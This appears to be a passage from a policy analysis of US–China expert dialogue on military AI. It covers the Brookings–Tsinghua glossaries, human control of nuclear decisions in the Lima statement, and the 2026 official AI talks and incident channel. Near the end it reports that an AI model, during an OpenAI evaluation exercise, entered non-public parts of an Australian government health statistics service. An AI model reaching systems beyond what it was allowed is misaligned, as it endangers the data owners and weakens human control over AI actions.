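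Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, divides such a crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts it, an AI-enabled system acts, the action causes harm, and the injured country responds. The response may involve more AI-enabled systems, which can also fail. Since governments cannot deal with every cause at once, Sisson suggests three ways to set priorities. They could multiply the probability of each kind of crisis by its seriousness, count the foreseeable scenarios that lead to it, or begin with the systems closest to military use. Sisson admits that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities and no reason to trust one method more than the others. Sun would start with the systems closest to use and keep watching the rest, because an immature technology may advance suddenly.

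Kahl explains why the usual methods of arms control fit AI badly. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can hardly tell a drone that runs AI software from one that does not, and checking the software could expose military secrets. He therefore prefers steps that neither side would regret even if the other did little in return. The two countries could:

- notify each other of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled systems such as drone swarms
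- exchange their principles for testing military AI, without sharing code
- promise not to fake each other's official communications with AI
- require a human to authorize any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime
- promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems

The fourth proposal would avoid the problem of definitions by applying to every weapon, so nobody would have to decide which ones are autonomous. Kahl also wants mutual definitions of dangerous military actions, such as the "intentional disruption of function" of a system. More than a year after the first glossaries came out, the leader of the American team still had a list of terms for the two countries to define together.

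The Chinese authors put more weight on politics. Sun argues that technical measures will not bring stability without political trust and legal norms. Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" and lists US export controls and technology alliances among the causes of mistrust. Kahl hopes modest measures will reduce misunderstanding even while the two countries remain rivals. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since Xiao also recommends gradual, concrete steps, including exchanges on AI safety.

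Both Chinese authors want "red lines", but they mean different things by the phrase. Sun means military uses of AI that every major power should rule out. Xiao means sensitive areas where the two countries cannot cooperate, and which they should stop enlarging. The fact that two colleagues at CISS use the phrase differently in the same paper is a good argument for glossaries.

Sun also warns that human control is often nominal. Militaries may say a human is "in the loop" when that person only gives formal approval and has little chance to intervene.

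A similar concern appears in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University published in September 2026. According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, Jiang called for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. Jiang, a participant in the dialogue, was making much the same point as its critics, two years after the teams had published separate definitions of the term.

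Sisson and Jiang agree on a good deal. Sisson would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. As Reuters describes them, these rules are weaker than Kahl's 2025 proposal. Kahl would ban any use of AI to interfere with nuclear command systems, while Sisson's rule would still allow attacks ordered by a human.

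Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental or unauthorized. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Reuters also cites, has doubts about the existing crisis line. She wrote that Chinese officers will not talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An AI-enabled cyberattack might leave only minutes to respond.

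### Official use

No known official document cites or adopts either glossary, although one could exist among internal papers or in Chinese military literature. Reuters reported in September 2026 that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by Sisson and Jiang. Qi Haotian, who belonged to the Chinese glossary's working group, writes that Track II dialogues on military AI have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example. He then calls for breaking through bureaucratic barriers so that the experts' findings reach military decision-makers.

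Officials could use the glossaries' wording without having been influenced by them. A Chinese diplomat who speaks of unacceptable autonomous weapons, for example, is repeating the government's own 2022 paper. An official text would be better evidence of influence if it cited the glossaries or repeated something the experts wrote themselves, such as the Chinese team's account of meaningful human control.

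## The Biden–Xi statement and the official talks: what the order of events shows

In a very short statement after the meeting in Lima, Peru, the White House said Biden and Xi had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly. China's account of the meeting included the point about nuclear weapons too. China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement an important first step by two nuclear powers toward dealing with a long-term strategic risk.

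The Lima statement is not a treaty, sets up no inspections or exchanges of information, and does not specify what human control requires. Any software it might apply to would be part of each country's most secret systems, so neither can check whether the other is keeping its word.

### Earlier versions of the promise

American officials had the idea well before Lima. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The commission said this was already US policy. The American, British and French governments made the commitment in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Pentagon repeated it that October in its Nuclear Posture Review, which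 sets out US nuclear policy.

The dialogue's version came later, at least in print. In April 2024 Hass and Kahl wrote for Brookings that the two teams had reached a common understanding on human control over nuclear use. The four texts differ in what they cover:

| Text | Date | What must stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper | July 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
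| US Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | the same actions, with a human "in the loop" |
| Hass and Kahl for Brookings | April 2024 | "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Lima statement | November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

Suppose an AI system that watches for missile launches mistakenly reports an attack and recommends a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide approves it. This satisfies the Lima statement, because a human made the decision. Under the 2022 texts, humans should also have been involved in producing the warning, because it was critical to informing that decision.

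On this point the Lima statement is closer to the dialogue's wording than to what the US government had said in 2022. The statement and the dialogue both cover the decision itself and leave out the steps that lead up to it. This similarity is the closest thing in the public record to documentary evidence that the dialogue influenced the statement, but it is weak evidence. The words are ordinary, and two groups could easily have chosen them separately. One would also expect a shorter promise when one government asks a more reluctant one to accept its policy, because the clause about informing decisions would extend to early-warning systems and intelligence analysis.

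### What the participants claim

Kahl made the most careful claim at the Brookings webinar. He said that the presidents endorsed a principle the teams had already agreed on, but he did not say that the presidents got it from the dialogue. The published record supports his claim, since the April article came out seven months before the presidents met in Lima.

Kahl's career suggests that the principle may have passed from the US government to the dialogue rather than the reverse. His office at the Pentagon was responsible for the Nuclear Posture Review, and the principle was already stated US policy by the time he led the American team.

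Forrest's claim that the progress came from the glossary is much harder to defend. The first American list came out eleven weeks before Lima, but the teams had already announced their agreement on nuclear weapons in April, when the glossary was still a plan. Forrest also spoke as if the presidents had agreed to put a safe system in place, but they had not.

The nuclear principle is poor evidence for Meserole's theory that norms agreed between two powers later spread to others, because three allied governments adopted the principle first and China followed two years later. Meserole told the webinar that there was now some evidence for the theory.

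The anonymous participant who credited Track II with getting AI into the results of the November 2023 summit was referring to such talks in general, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was one of several. At that summit, near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of AI. Days earlier, the South China Morning Post had cited unnamed sources who expected the presidents to pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge, but the newspaper's report suggests that officials were already considering something like the Lima statement a year before it appeared and five months before Brookings published the principle.

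### Why China agreed

The American government therefore did not get the idea from the dialogue. The principle was new for China, and it is more plausible that years of discussion made Chinese officials more willing to accept it.

Hass and Kahl came close to claiming this in April 2024, when they wrote that the teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. They also proposed topics for the coming official talks, including unintended military escalation, cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, the use of AI to make dangerous pathogens, and deepfakes that interfere in the other country's politics.

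The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and Hass later called them "shambolic". White House and State Department officials led the American delegation. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry and civilian agencies for science, industry and the internet, so the PLA was again missing. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about US technology restrictions.

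Yet six months later Xi accepted the nuclear principle. The order of events is consistent with the dialogue having helped. Chinese experts, some with ties to the PLA, had agreed to the principle by April, and Xiao and Zhu say that summary reports went to government departments. An official who had read one would have known that Chinese specialists had already examined the idea and accepted it.

But a simpler explanation is that the American government asked. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made. Chinese leaders needed little persuading. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and the Communist Party, which insists on commanding the army, has little reason to let software launch missiles.

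China's hesitation probably had more to do with its dislike of nuclear arms talks with Washington. In July 2024 it suspended official arms control consultations to protest US arms sales to Taiwan. The change between July and November was most likely a political decision about what to give Biden at his last meeting with Xi. NHPR reported that Biden wanted to consolidate his gains with Xi and keep relations stable until Trump took over. A statement that required no concessions from China would have been easy for it to offer.

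The dialogue could also have helped by giving American officials reason to think that Beijing might accept the principle, since Chinese experts close to their government had already done so. The officials would then have had reason to think the request was worth a place on a crowded summit agenda. This would be a real but small effect, and there is no public evidence for it. Sullivan's remarks in Lima, as NHPR reported them, do not mention unofficial talks, but that is only weak evidence against it.

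The order of events rules out the dialogue as the source for the American side. It doesn't show whether the experts had made the Chinese government more receptive or the government decided on its own, though the second explanation needs fewer assumptions.

### The official talks of 2026

If the dialogue had laid the groundwork for official talks, its influence might appear when they resumed. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The results of the first two meetings included an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

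Economic officials began the detailed work in September. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not answer at once. Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI within the trade talks. In the Global Times report, "first" applies to the trade talks, but it also shows that the ministry hardly treated the new dialogue as a continuation of the Geneva talks.

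On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced two results from the summit: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

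The two governments used different names for their official talks. China's foreign ministry called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had chosen the term, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but many researchers use it only for systems far more capable than any human. A Chinese official reading the American text could reasonably wonder whether it covers the AI in use today. The glossaries from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are meant to expose such differences.

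### Whether the November round took place

Bessent described his goals for the next round on 10 November, in a speech at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The agenda would include ways to assess advanced models before their release and to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects.

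A week later the governments had still not announced a date. Neither had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. A recent case shows why the definition of a reportable incident matters. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The channel's published terms do not make clear whether the United States should have told China about the break-in, which affected another country's government and seems to have done little damage.

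According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for alerts, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place. They may have held it quietly or postponed it. Kyle Chan of Brookings told an audience there in October, according to China Daily, that he hoped the round would produce a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents. He thought both were feasible, but there is no public sign yet that either is working.

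### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

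The military agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement if both governments endorsed it, because it covers conventional weapons. But the Chinese account does not mention such an agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Both governments put the nuclear principle in their written accounts after Lima, whereas the public evidence for a military agreement after Shenzhen was a treasury secretary's television interview.

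Bessent's wording also shifted. He first spoke of any military decision that AI makes, then of "major military actions", and finally said that no major operation should begin without a human involved. If a human must take part in every military decision that AI makes, a drone that chooses its own targets is forbidden, unless an operator who only watches it counts as involved. A rule that covers only the launch of major operations would allow the drone and nearly everything else that militaries want to do with AI. This narrower reading is more likely, since Pentagon policy permits autonomous weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

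On the same day, Trump and Xi joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Looking for the dialogue in the 2026 talks

None of the officials named in these reports is a known member of the dialogue. The Treasury ran the new talks, but the dialogue's American team has its best connections to the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House of earlier administrations. China's commerce ministry announced the talks, while the Chinese members' visible ties are to the foreign ministry and the PLA.

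Nothing indicates that John L. Thornton, whose name is on the Brookings center that Hass directs, supplied China's position that AI should stay under human control. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Thornton and the columnist Thomas Friedman on 23 October that China and the United States should keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But the two governments had agreed on their AI dialogue a month earlier, and Wang was repeating a formula from China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

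The agenda of the official talks fits somewhat better with the idea that the dialogue had influence. The dialogue's fourteenth round, in February 2026, gave priority to loss of control over AI systems and to misuse by non-state actors, months before officials took up human oversight and serious incidents. But Siddiqui and colleagues had already found wide overlap on such risks in American and Chinese documents from 2025 or earlier, so officials could have taken the agenda from their own governments' papers.

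In April 2024, Hass and Kahl asked which channels the two countries should use to clarify their intentions when a deepfake made in one spreads in the other. That idea is related to the incident channel but limited to fake media. Jiang's military hotline is closer, but Jiang proposed it publicly in September 2026, the same month as Bessent's proposal, so it can hardly have been the source unless Jiang had already argued for it in private. Other groups had also been working on crisis communication. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, has a project to build a resilient communications system for governments in a conflict. The model that LaRoche cites, contact between Washington and Moscow in a crisis, dates from the Cold War. With so many possible sources, a general resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

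Parts of the channel are still unfinished, and officials now need a rule for which incidents are serious enough to report. In Dubai in November 2025, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams worked on sorting AI risks into tiers. If the governments adopt a threshold that follows those tiers, or borrow a definition the experts wrote, the case that the dialogue influenced them will be much stronger than it is for the sentence from Lima.
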